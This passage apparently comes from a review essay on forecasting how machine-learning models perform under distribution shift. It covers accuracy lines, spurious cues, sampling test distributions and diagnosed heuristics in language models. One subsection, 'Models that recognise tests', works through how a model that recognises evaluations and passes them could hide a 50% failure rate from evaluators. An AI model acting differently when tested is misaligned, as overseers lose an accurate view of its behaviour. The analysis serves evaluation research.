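Fitting the line for accuracy requires labelled target inputs. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate it for neural networks without those labels. They measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer on the source and on the target. On the probit scale, these agreement rates also formed a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. When the linear relationship was weak for accuracy, it was also weak for agreement.

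The simplest version of the method fits a line to the agreement rates, which takes no target labels. If the fit is tight, the method uses the line's slope and offset to convert each model's source accuracy into a prediction for the target. For ImageNet-V2 the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274, so the prediction for the model with 76% on ImageNet is 66.0%, two points more than the accuracy line gives.

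A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others. Its average error was between 0.27 and 3.93 percentage points on the eight datasets with a tight line, and mostly below 1.5. On the two datasets without a tight line, its average error was about 5 points, but the rival methods usually did worse there. Most of those methods use confidence scores. The refined version needs several models, but they can be snapshots of a single network taken at different stages of training. With snapshots, the average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

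Agreement between networks is not guaranteed to track their accuracy. Baek and colleagues say there was no prior reason to expect the two lines to match, and for other kinds of model, such as random forests, they don't. If every available network relied on the same misleading feature, the networks could agree on the target distribution and all be wrong.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also report shifts where the source score predicts the target score poorly. Besides the noisy CIFAR-10 images, the clearest example is Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours. The target images come from a hospital absent from the training data and differ mainly in how the laboratory stained and scanned the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on the source scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the target. Averaging ten training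 runs of each model did not remove the spread. Baek and colleagues give an R² of 0.263 for this shift.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the trend on the same images could be inverse rather than merely absent. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Among the models built on any one network, higher source accuracy nearly always went with lower target accuracy.

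The source accuracies in that experiment covered only a narrow range, so the researchers trained more models, penalizing them for relying on the same features as one another. The new models covered a wider range of source accuracies, and the falling trend became obvious, as did a rising one. Target accuracy seems to improve with source accuracy up to a point and then decline.

Earlier studies missed these inverse correlations partly because of which models they plotted. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical band and the falling trends were no longer visible. These models were trained to differ from each other, so they may not resemble models anyone would deploy. However, the researchers also tested five other datasets using only standard training methods, and found inverse correlations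 to some extent on four of them. When the correlation is inverse, choosing the model with the best source score means passing over the models that do best on the target.

### How a misleading cue turns the line over

A spurious cue, such as the ink marks around a suspicious mole, correlates with the right answer in the source distribution but not reliably in the target distribution.

Suppose a model has to sort objects into two classes. Their shape indicates the right class 85% of the time in both distributions. Their colour indicates it 98% of the time in the source and 2% of the time in the target. If a model follows colour on a random share w of the inputs and shape on the rest, its accuracies are

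acc_P = 0.85 + 0.13w and acc_Q = 0.85 − 0.83w.

Such a model loses 6.4 points on the target for every point it gains on the source by relying more on colour. The last column of the table shows a milder target, where the colours are reversed for one object in ten and the rest are as in the source.

| Share of inputs on which the model follows colour | Source | Target with all colours reversed | Target with one in ten reversed |
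|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| 100% | 98% | 2% | 88.4% |

Trained models behave in much the same way. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same colour reversal. A model trained in the ordinary way scored about 99% in training and 14% on the target, while a model restricted to shape scored near 85% on both.

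With these numbers, the line slopes downward whenever colour is right less than 85% of the time in the target, because colour is then a worse guide than shape. The cue therefore doesn't have to reverse completely. Above 85%, relying on colour still helps and the line slopes upward. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition, in which the cue either reverses or becomes sufficiently noisy.

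The direction of the trend also depends on how the plotted models differ. If they all ignore colour and differ only in how well they recognise shapes, their source and target scores rise together, even on the target where every colour is reversed. A plot of such models would not show that a model that uses colour might depart from the trend.

### Benchmarks and averages that hide a reversal

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the rising line on many benchmarks reflects a fault in the benchmarks and is not evidence that models rarely rely on spurious cues. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a spurious cue, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line, so most are poor tests of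 whether models rely on such cues.

This makes the line weaker evidence that models use sound processes, but not a worse predictor for targets that resemble the benchmarks. It does raise doubts about how often future targets will resemble them. Neither the studies that found lines nor those that found failures randomly sampled the shifts that occur when models are used, so the share of benchmarks that show a line isn't a reliable estimate of the odds that a new target will.

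A rising line can also hide a subset of the target on which the trend reverses, as in the last column of the colour table. The models that rely most on colour score best overall but score 2% on the reversed tenth of the objects. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such subsets in real benchmarks. Its method, OODSelect, takes a table of which models got which target inputs right and looks for a large subset of inputs on which models with higher source accuracy do worse.

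In one case, models were tested on detecting any abnormality in chest X-rays from a different hospital system than the source images. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 across all the target images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total. The positive correlation must therefore depend on the remaining 23%.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and tested it on others, to guard against finding a negative correlation just by searching hard enough. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed only a weak one, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The subsets varied greatly in size. For PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal was only 6% of the target. In the preprint, the researchers call the overall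 line "often" an artifact of averaging, but in the published version they claim only that it can be one.

It is less clear how a hospital could use the X-ray result. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. But the researchers' label for one group of these conditions applied to 68% of the images in the subset and 61% of all target images, so the diagnosis alone would not identify the affected patients. OODSelect also requires correct labels for the target images, so it can find a reversal only after someone has labelled them.

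### Language models

There is less evidence on language, and it is mixed. Miller and colleagues mention an earlier recreation of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, on which models' scores followed a line as they had on recreated image tests. The hundred copies of BERT had nearly equal scores on MNLI, a natural language inference test, so no line through those scores could have predicted how widely the copies would differ on the HANS swaps. Teney and colleagues also found an inverse pattern in another group's published results on three inference benchmarks with severe shifts. The same group's results on question answering, where the shifts were milder, showed a positive correlation.

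In the largest of these comparisons, Salaudeen and colleagues tested 710 models, ranging from BERT to GPT-2, that classify online comments as toxic or not. The source and target comments differed in which groups of people they mentioned. The correlation between source and target scores reversed on a subset of 25,000 comments, nearly half of the target.

These results may not carry over to the language models of 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the lines in *Accuracy on the Line* mostly describe models trained on examples from the source distribution. People usually give a current language model a task without first training it on examples of that task. The nearest equivalent in the image experiments is a set of ImageNet models that Miller and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and its recreation without training them on CIFAR-10. Those models formed a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy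 from source to target. A line fitted to specialised classifiers would therefore be a poor guide to a general-purpose model, and a forecaster would need to fit a new line to models of that kind.

### What the forecaster must already have

The line is useful when a forecaster can't run the new model on labelled target inputs. Another organisation may hold those inputs and have published scores for other models, or the new model may not exist yet and its developer may want to estimate how much a planned gain on the source would raise the target score. Miller and colleagues suggest a further use. Lines tend to appear for groups of similar shifts, so a line on one recreated test set is a reason to expect one on the next, though the forecaster has to judge which shifts count as similar.

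Within those limits, the line predicts the ranking of models and their accuracy, but the copies of ResNet-50 showed on ObjectNet that it does not predict which inputs a model will get wrong.

With unlabelled target inputs and several networks, the agreement check can also show that the source score is a poor guide. On Camelyon17 the agreement line had an R² of 0.226, so a hospital running the check would have had reason not to choose a model by its source score. The check would not have identified which of the models with 95% on the source would do no better than chance on the target.

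## Can testing on many distributions replace knowledge of the process?

Each line in *Accuracy on the Line* relates accuracy on one source distribution to accuracy on one target. A forecaster could instead test a model on dozens of distributions. The case for outcome sampling is strongest if those distributions are a random sample from a larger population, like the voters in a poll. If the target comes from the same population, the model's results on the sample support a forecast for the target, however the model solves the task.

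### Distributions as a sample

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for training models, but it applies equally to testing them. One of the paper's examples is iWildCam, the collection of wildlife photos, where each camera is its own distribution. The paper assumes that the cameras in the training data and future cameras are drawn from the same population.

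A model f has an expected error R_D(f) on each distribution D. The average of these errors hides the bad cases, and Eastwood and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee anything about the worst case if distributions may differ in arbitrary ways. They look instead for a level of error t that the model stays within on a chosen share α of the population:

Pr_D [ R_D(f) ≤ t ] ≥ α.

With α = 0.95, the error is at most t on 95% of cameras, and with α = 1, t is the worst-case error.

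Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, applies similar reasoning to tests of people. A student's mark on an essay depends partly on the topic and the marker. The theory therefore treats topics and markers as samples too and estimates how much the mark would change with different ones.

Suppose an evaluator draws k distributions and tests n inputs from each. The variance of the estimated mean accuracy is

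τ²/k + v/(kn),

where τ is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across distributions and v is the average variance of single answers within a distribution. Testing more inputs from the same distributions shrinks only the second term, which is usually small already.

If a model has a mean accuracy of 80% and a τ of 15 points, testing it on 1,000 inputs from each of ten distributions estimates that mean with a standard error of 4.76 points. Ten times as many inputs from the same distributions would reduce the standard error only to 4.74 points, whereas spreading the original 10,000 inputs over 200 distributions, with 50 from each, would reduce it to 1.1. An evaluator who ignored the grouping and treated the 10,000 inputs as independent would report 0.4 points, about a twelfth of the true figure for ten distributions.

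Eastwood and colleagues prove a similar result for their criterion. An estimate of t can be inaccurate in the size of the error or in the share of the population that stays within it. Testing more inputs per distribution reduces the first inaccuracy, but only testing more distributions reduces the second.

### How many distributions are enough?

Suppose a model fails on a distribution if its accuracy there is below a set minimum, and the evaluator tests enough inputs from each distribution to tell. If the model would fail on a share p of a population of distributions, it will pass on all k distributions drawn at random from that population with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of failures when the model has passed every test.

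| Distributions tested, no failures | Share of the population that may still fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 3/n rule for rare failures also applies here, with n as the number of distributions. Several standard datasets for this kind of research, including PACS, have only four or six distributions, which Eastwood and colleagues say is too few for a meaningful comparison of how methods perform in bad cases.

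The bad cases can be far from the average. On iWildCam's 48 test cameras, a model trained in the ordinary way had a median loss of 0.76 and a mean loss of 1.31, but on the worst camera its loss was 5.25. (Loss here is a penalty for wrong answers that grows with the model's confidence in them.)

If a single new distribution comes from the same population as the 20 already tested, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the one on which the model does worst. The chance that it does worse on the new one than on all the others is then 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The 14% in the table is higher because it allows for the possibility that the 20 happened to be unusually easy.

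The number of distributions needed to estimate a model's mean accuracy depends on how much its accuracy varies across them. With about 740 distributions, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimate within 5 points of the true mean at 95% confidence, whatever the pattern of variation. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, 64 distributions are enough when the standard deviation is 20 points, 18 when it is 10 points, and 7 when it is 5 points.

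Seven test distributions are too few to show that accuracy varies this little. Suppose a model scores 90% on nine out of ten distributions and 20% on the tenth, for a mean of 83%. A random sample of seven will include none of the bad distributions 48% of the time. The evaluator then sees seven scores of 90%, concludes that accuracy doesn't vary, and overestimates the mean by 7 points. Even if the evaluator knew the exact mean, accuracy on a particular target distribution could be 20 points away from it when the standard deviation is 10 points.

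Ranking two models takes fewer distributions than estimating each model's accuracy, because two models tend to do badly on the same distributions. If each model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.95, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Nine distributions are then enough to estimate the average gap to within 5 points, while estimating each model's mean accuracy that precisely would take 64.

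### Forecasting a language model's score on another task

For language models, the distributions are usually benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and researchers have tried to predict scores on one from scores on the others.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed language models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In his structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences a few hidden capabilities, which determine its scores apart from measurement error. He withheld one task at a time and estimated five capabilities from the other 18. He then used the 80% of language models that scored lowest on the withheld task to estimate how much each capability matters for it, and predicted the scores of the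 top 20%.

The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from size alone and 1.473 for observational scaling laws, an alternative method that compresses the benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. These errors are on a transformed scale that doesn't convert directly into percentage points.

A model's record on other tasks thus predicts its score much better than its size does. However, there is little evidence that the structured model is better than its rival. The difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about sequences of events, on which all three methods did badly.

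Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, studied more recent systems, using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. He asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work, measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. He had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations (the same model at two effort settings counts as two).

In a structural test, Zhu looked for a statistical factor specific to the economic benchmarks and found none. His rule for counting factors retained just one for the whole set. In a predictive test, he withheld each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted better than one, lowering the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. This advantage held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but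 reversed for methods based on decision trees.

The gain was small, but it came from a three-factor description that none of the usual criteria would have selected. A set of capabilities can evidently improve forecasts without being the best description of how the scores are structured, let alone of how the models work. Zhu notes that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test, because in his test the other three could still help predict the fourth.

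In both experiments, the forecaster knew how other models had done on the withheld task. Fitting a line for ImageNet-V2 requires the same kind of information. These methods are useful for predicting how a new model will do on a benchmark that other models have already attempted, but neither experiment tested predictions for a task that no model had attempted.

### Forecasting single answers

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took on the harder problem of predicting which questions a language model would get right on tasks and benchmarks not used to build the predictor.

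The researchers first wrote 18 rubrics to describe the questions. Each rubric rates a question from 0 to 5 or more on one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or the need to model other minds. In one of their examples, a character looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question also has a nineteenth score for how hard its answer is to guess.

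For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a predictor to estimate the chance of a correct answer from these 19 numbers. They compared it with a predictor based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words in a question) and with a version of LLaMA they had fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

The table gives each predictor's AUC-ROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

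| Predictor | New questions from the same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, but their predictor trains in four seconds on a laptop chip, while the fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings become the better predictors as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, they rank about three in four pairs correctly, while the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing.

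This is good evidence that outcomes can help predict which inputs a model will get wrong, which the lines in the last section could not do. The predictor works without correct answers for the target questions and without running the language model on them.

The average hides a difference between kinds of model, though. For GPT-4o, the figure fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, and the other reasoning models ended at about 0.7 as well. Current leading models are mostly of this kind. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in their collection, which had too few very hard questions and didn't cover every combination of demands. They expect better coverage to bring the figures for new benchmarks up to those for familiar tasks, but they didn't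 test this. (These are the results in the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press notice.)

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) shows how much prediction depends on the questions and on how the predictor describes them. The researchers paired 41 language models with 12 predictors each, all based on the text of the question. They trained the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, and tested them on the rest. Most of the 492 pairs did about as well as guessing, and only a few reached an AUC-ROC near 0.7. When the researchers tested the predictors on BIG-Bench Hard without retraining, prediction was even harder, and the best pairs on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best.

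Word embeddings scored 0.805 in one study, and similar methods scored barely above 0.5 in the other. The mix of questions probably explains part of this gap. In a collection of 20 benchmarks, some are much harder than others, so a predictor can do well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. This helps much less within MMLU-Pro and not at all on a benchmark the predictor has never seen, which would also explain the drop to 0.480.

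Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a set limit, if the predictor rejects the rest. This measure is closer to what an operator needs. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and predictor could keep a good share of the questions, which is unsurprising because the best language model was already right 75% of the time. With a limit of 10% or less, the share dropped drastically.

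### Do demand ratings describe the task or the model?

Someone who defines constructs by process could object that these ratings are not purely about outcomes, since "logical reasoning" sounds like something that happens inside a model. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, describes a rating as "how much that ability contributes to successful task completion". In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a secondary author of the original study calls the scales "general (universal) cognitive abilities".

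The predictions don't depend on this reading, and they would stay the same if the scales were renamed A to R. The rater sees the question but not the language model's answer or internals. The predictor then learns from past results how often the model succeeds at each combination of ratings.

Zhou and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that comparing a question's demands with a system's abilities gives a causal explanation of the result. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 fails on a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low. They define an ability as the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time, so the explanation nearly restates the system's record. It would be more informative if the same internal mechanism produced success on every question with a high second demand, but they didn't look for one.

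Guesses about process influenced the choice of scales. The taxonomy comes largely from research on human minds and animals, and the researchers left out working memory and processing speed because they considered them uninformative about machines. One scale, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is, based on the hypothesis that a model may answer common questions from memory. The researchers expected this scale and two similar ones to account for an important part of the predictive power.

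The scales are also weakest where a model's difficulties differ from a person's. A rater would presumably say that 147 + 291 and 147 + 256 require the same level of quantitative reasoning, but the matching model gets the first right and the second wrong. A predictor based on the ratings could learn that this model is right on 91% of three-digit sums. To predict which sums the model gets wrong, the predictor would need a scale for columns that sum to 9, and nobody would think to add one without suspecting the matching rule or noticing a pattern in the errors.

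### Does the target belong to the population?

The sample-size calculations all assume that the tested distributions and the target are independent random draws from the same population. Few test collections meet this standard. Eastwood and colleagues concede that even iWildCam's test cameras may not be random draws, since the test distributions in its benchmark suite tend to be harder than the training ones.

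Benchmarks are further from a random sample, because researchers often build them by imitating or extending earlier ones. Suppose 20 benchmarks come in four families of five, and half the variation in a model's accuracy is between families. The 20 benchmarks then give an estimate of mean accuracy only about as precise as seven independent draws would. If whole families pass or fail together, 20 passes are equivalent to four independent passes, and the share of the population that may still fail rises from 14% to 53%.

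It isn't obvious how to sort benchmarks into families. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 language models. Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", often agreed no more closely with each other than with differently labeled ones. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared label did.

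One common bias benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so an evaluator who samples five benchmarks labelled "bias" can't assume that a sixth will behave like them. Desai and colleagues found this from test results alone, so outcomes can at least help to show which tests are redundant.

Outcomes can sometimes also warn about a target outside the sampled range. Eastwood and colleagues used a set of coloured handwritten digits in which shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in every distribution. Colour indicates it 80% of the time in one training distribution, 90% in the other and only 10% in the target, a drop that the training distributions give no reason to expect. A model that follows colour scores 80% and 90% on the training distributions, whereas a model that follows shape scores 75% on both, so one can see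 from the scores alone that the second model is steadier.

Training can exploit the same clue. After some ordinary training, the researchers switched to a method that, at its strictest setting, favours equal performance across distributions. It reached 71.4% on the target, against 27.9% for ordinary training throughout. The clue existed only because colour was more reliable in one training distribution than in the other. If colour had predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both, a model that follows colour would have performed as consistently as one that follows shape, and more accurately.

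### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also fail to represent ordinary use if the model's answers depend on something in the input that distinguishes the two. The model then behaves differently on tests than in ordinary use, and running more tests of the same kind only makes the estimate of its behavior on tests more precise.

An evaluator can greatly underestimate how often a model fails if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model would fail on half of all distributions in ordinary use, but has a 95% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and passes every test it recognises. Each test then has a 2.5% chance of revealing a failure, so the model has a 60% chance of passing 20 in a row. If it does, the evaluator would conclude that the model fails on at most 14% of distributions, when the true figure is 50%.

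An evaluator who knew the recognition rate could correct for it. With 95% recognition, an observed failure rate of 2.5% implies a true rate of 2.5% / 0.05 = 50%. But the result is sensitive to the recognition rate. If that rate were 90%, the same observation would imply a true failure rate of 25%. The evaluator therefore needs an accurate rate for the particular model and kind of test. The correction also assumes that, if the model recognised none of the tests, it would be as likely to fail on the ones it now recognises as on the others.

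Scores can mislead in this way even if the model has no concept of being tested. Test questions often leak into training data, which researchers call contamination, and a model may then recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Kearns lists contamination among the reasons a benchmark score can differ from the capability it is supposed to measure.

The obvious remedy is to draw the tests from records of ordinary use that are newer than the training data, so that nothing in the input marks them as tests. This requires no knowledge of the process. But it doesn't work for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, because testers have to stage these, and something in the input may reveal that they are staged.

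### Where the choice of tests comes from

The most serious objection to outcome sampling is that someone has to choose which distributions to test, and good choices often rely on guesses about the model's solution process, as the design of HANS did. If so, the forecast still depends on those guesses.

Sometimes evaluators don't have to guess which distributions to test, because they can list the whole population. A company that sells software for reading X-rays can list the hospitals that might buy it and pick 59 at random. No comparable list exists for the future uses of a general-purpose language model, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a different distribution. That decision can draw on a suspicion about how the model works. It can also draw on user complaints, logs of past failures and automated searches such as OODSelect, none of which requires a theory of how the model works.

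A defender of outcome sampling can also reply that a guess used to design a test is not knowledge of the process. An evaluator might suspect that a model ignores carries in addition and write 500 sums to find out. The score measures the model's performance on those sums whether or not the suspicion was right, and the forecast for similar sums relies only on the score.

The reply is sound, but it leaves out how many more tests an evaluator needs without a guess about how the model works. Random three-digit sums have a 95% chance of exposing the matching model after 32 tries, while an evaluator with the right suspicion needs only one. A correct guess saves more tests when the failure is rarer.

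None of the forecasts described here used a verified account of a model's internals. A guess about how a model works is most needed when a failure is too rare to turn up by chance and has not yet been recorded. Its value then depends on how often such guesses are right.

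## Have diagnoses of heuristics in language models predicted their failures?

Since 2023, several research groups have diagnosed heuristics in language models. Each diagnosis implies that the model should fail where its heuristic fails. Later results test some of these predictions, both for the models studied and for their successors.

### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based their diagnosis on language models' training, which consists mostly of predicting the next word of internet text. They expected this to bias models towards probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

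A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the decoding procedure is the same however probable the message is. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would still decode probable English sentences more accurately than improbable ones. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and that improbable inputs would lower accuracy, though less than improbable answers.

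They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. The table gives some of GPT-4's accuracies.

| What varied | Task | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The right answer | Reversing a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in a shift cipher | 21% | 11% |
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |

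The mistakes also sometimes resembled likely text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The forecast held for both models, and McCoy and colleagues made it without looking inside them. They hypothesized one bias in the solution process but had no account of the steps GPT-4 uses to decode a cipher. But the hypothesis predicts only the direction of an effect. The gap was 38 points for decoding and 44 for reversal, and a forecaster could not have derived either number from the training objective. The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected errors, so their results don't show how often improbable answers cause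 mistakes in ordinary use.

### The same forecast for a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024. Training for reasoning might have removed the bias, but much of o1's training was probably still next-word prediction.

The forecast that accuracy would be higher when the correct answer was more probable held on all four tasks used to test it. On the cipher, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. This gap was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4, so someone who expected GPT-4's weakness to persist would have been right. But if they had also expected GPT-4's accuracy, they would have greatly underestimated o1, which did almost as well on the least probable messages as GPT-4 had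 done on probable ones.

The forecast about rare tasks was less accurate. On the original five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Scores that high leave no room for a difference between versions, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was worse at sorting into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. It was also worse at the rare cipher than at the common one, unless the message was highly probable.

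The evidence on later models is indirect. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was given an enciphered string of nonsense words. R1 could decode it, but not consistently, and its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about the result because it "does not make sense in English". This is the bias McCoy and colleagues described, though the evidence comes from a single query.

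Counting has become much more reliable. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is more common in text than 29. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a test of six newer models on five letter-counting questions, with 100 attempts at each. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with high reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The test did not compare common and rare answers, so the bias may still exist, but with high reasoning it could explain at most 20 errors in 3,000 attempts on these easy questions.

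The forecast about probable answers therefore held from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview. It may have still held after GPT-4 because o1's training probably included a great deal of next-word prediction, the presumed cause of the effect.

### A diagnosis from inside the model

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* bases its diagnosis, the "bag of heuristics", on the internals of four models, chiefly Llama3-8B. The researchers looked for the parts of the model that do arithmetic. They gave the model "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered. They repeated this for each component and found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

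About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's units, were enough to keep the circuit working. The researchers then plotted which problems activated each unit. One unit responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such simple pattern.

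Two experiments tested whether these heuristics produce the answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where that heuristic applies, and fell less on other problems. In the second, they used the numbers in each problem to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off units belonging to those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units from unrelated heuristics.

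These forecasts succeeded, but they predict what happens when someone damages the model. The diagnosis explained the errors of an undamaged model much less well. The researchers compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers and traced the errors to a weaker combined push towards the right answer, but the difference was slight, so it is a poor basis for identifying wrong answers. The wrong answers even had more heuristic units associated with them on average.

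One possible reason is that the researchers built the circuit only from problems the model got right, so the 96% describes only the model's successes. If a model gets 95 of 100 problems right, an account of it can reproduce all 95 correct answers without explaining the five errors.

The diagnosis of Llama3-8B also covers only numbers between 0 and 1,000, which the model processes as single tokens. The researchers warn that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently. Their evidence doesn't support predictions about twenty-digit sums, or about a later model that processes numbers differently.

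### When the stated rule is not the intended one

Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule it is using. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected such rules for ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

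The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with the colours written as digits. Each model had to give both the output grid and the rule. The researchers then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the demonstrations, or incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

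With access to Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. (People saw pictures and not digits, and the team couldn't classify about 19% of their rules.)

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often each kind of rule went with a correct grid:

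| Model | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% | 24% |

Unintended rules fit every demonstration but failed on the new grid about half the time for o3 and Gemini, and more often for Claude. Ranking o3's answers only by the kind of rule gives an AUC-ROC of about 0.84, close to that of demand ratings on familiar tasks.

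This is good evidence that heuristics are associated with failure, but it is of little use for forecasting. The judges needed to know the intended rule, and anyone who knows it can apply it to the new grid and mark the answer directly. The model had also already seen the new grid when it wrote its rule. A proper forecast would take an unintended rule that happened to succeed on one grid and predict its failure on another. A case described by Beger and colleagues shows why this is hard. Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, and the researchers expect it to fail only on variations where the bottom shape is not the least dense.

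A diagnosis of a single answer may not apply when the model tries the same puzzle again. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times on each model. The overall share of each kind of rule was stable across runs, but only 54% to 56% of the puzzles got the same kind of rule all three times.

### More tests of the same rule

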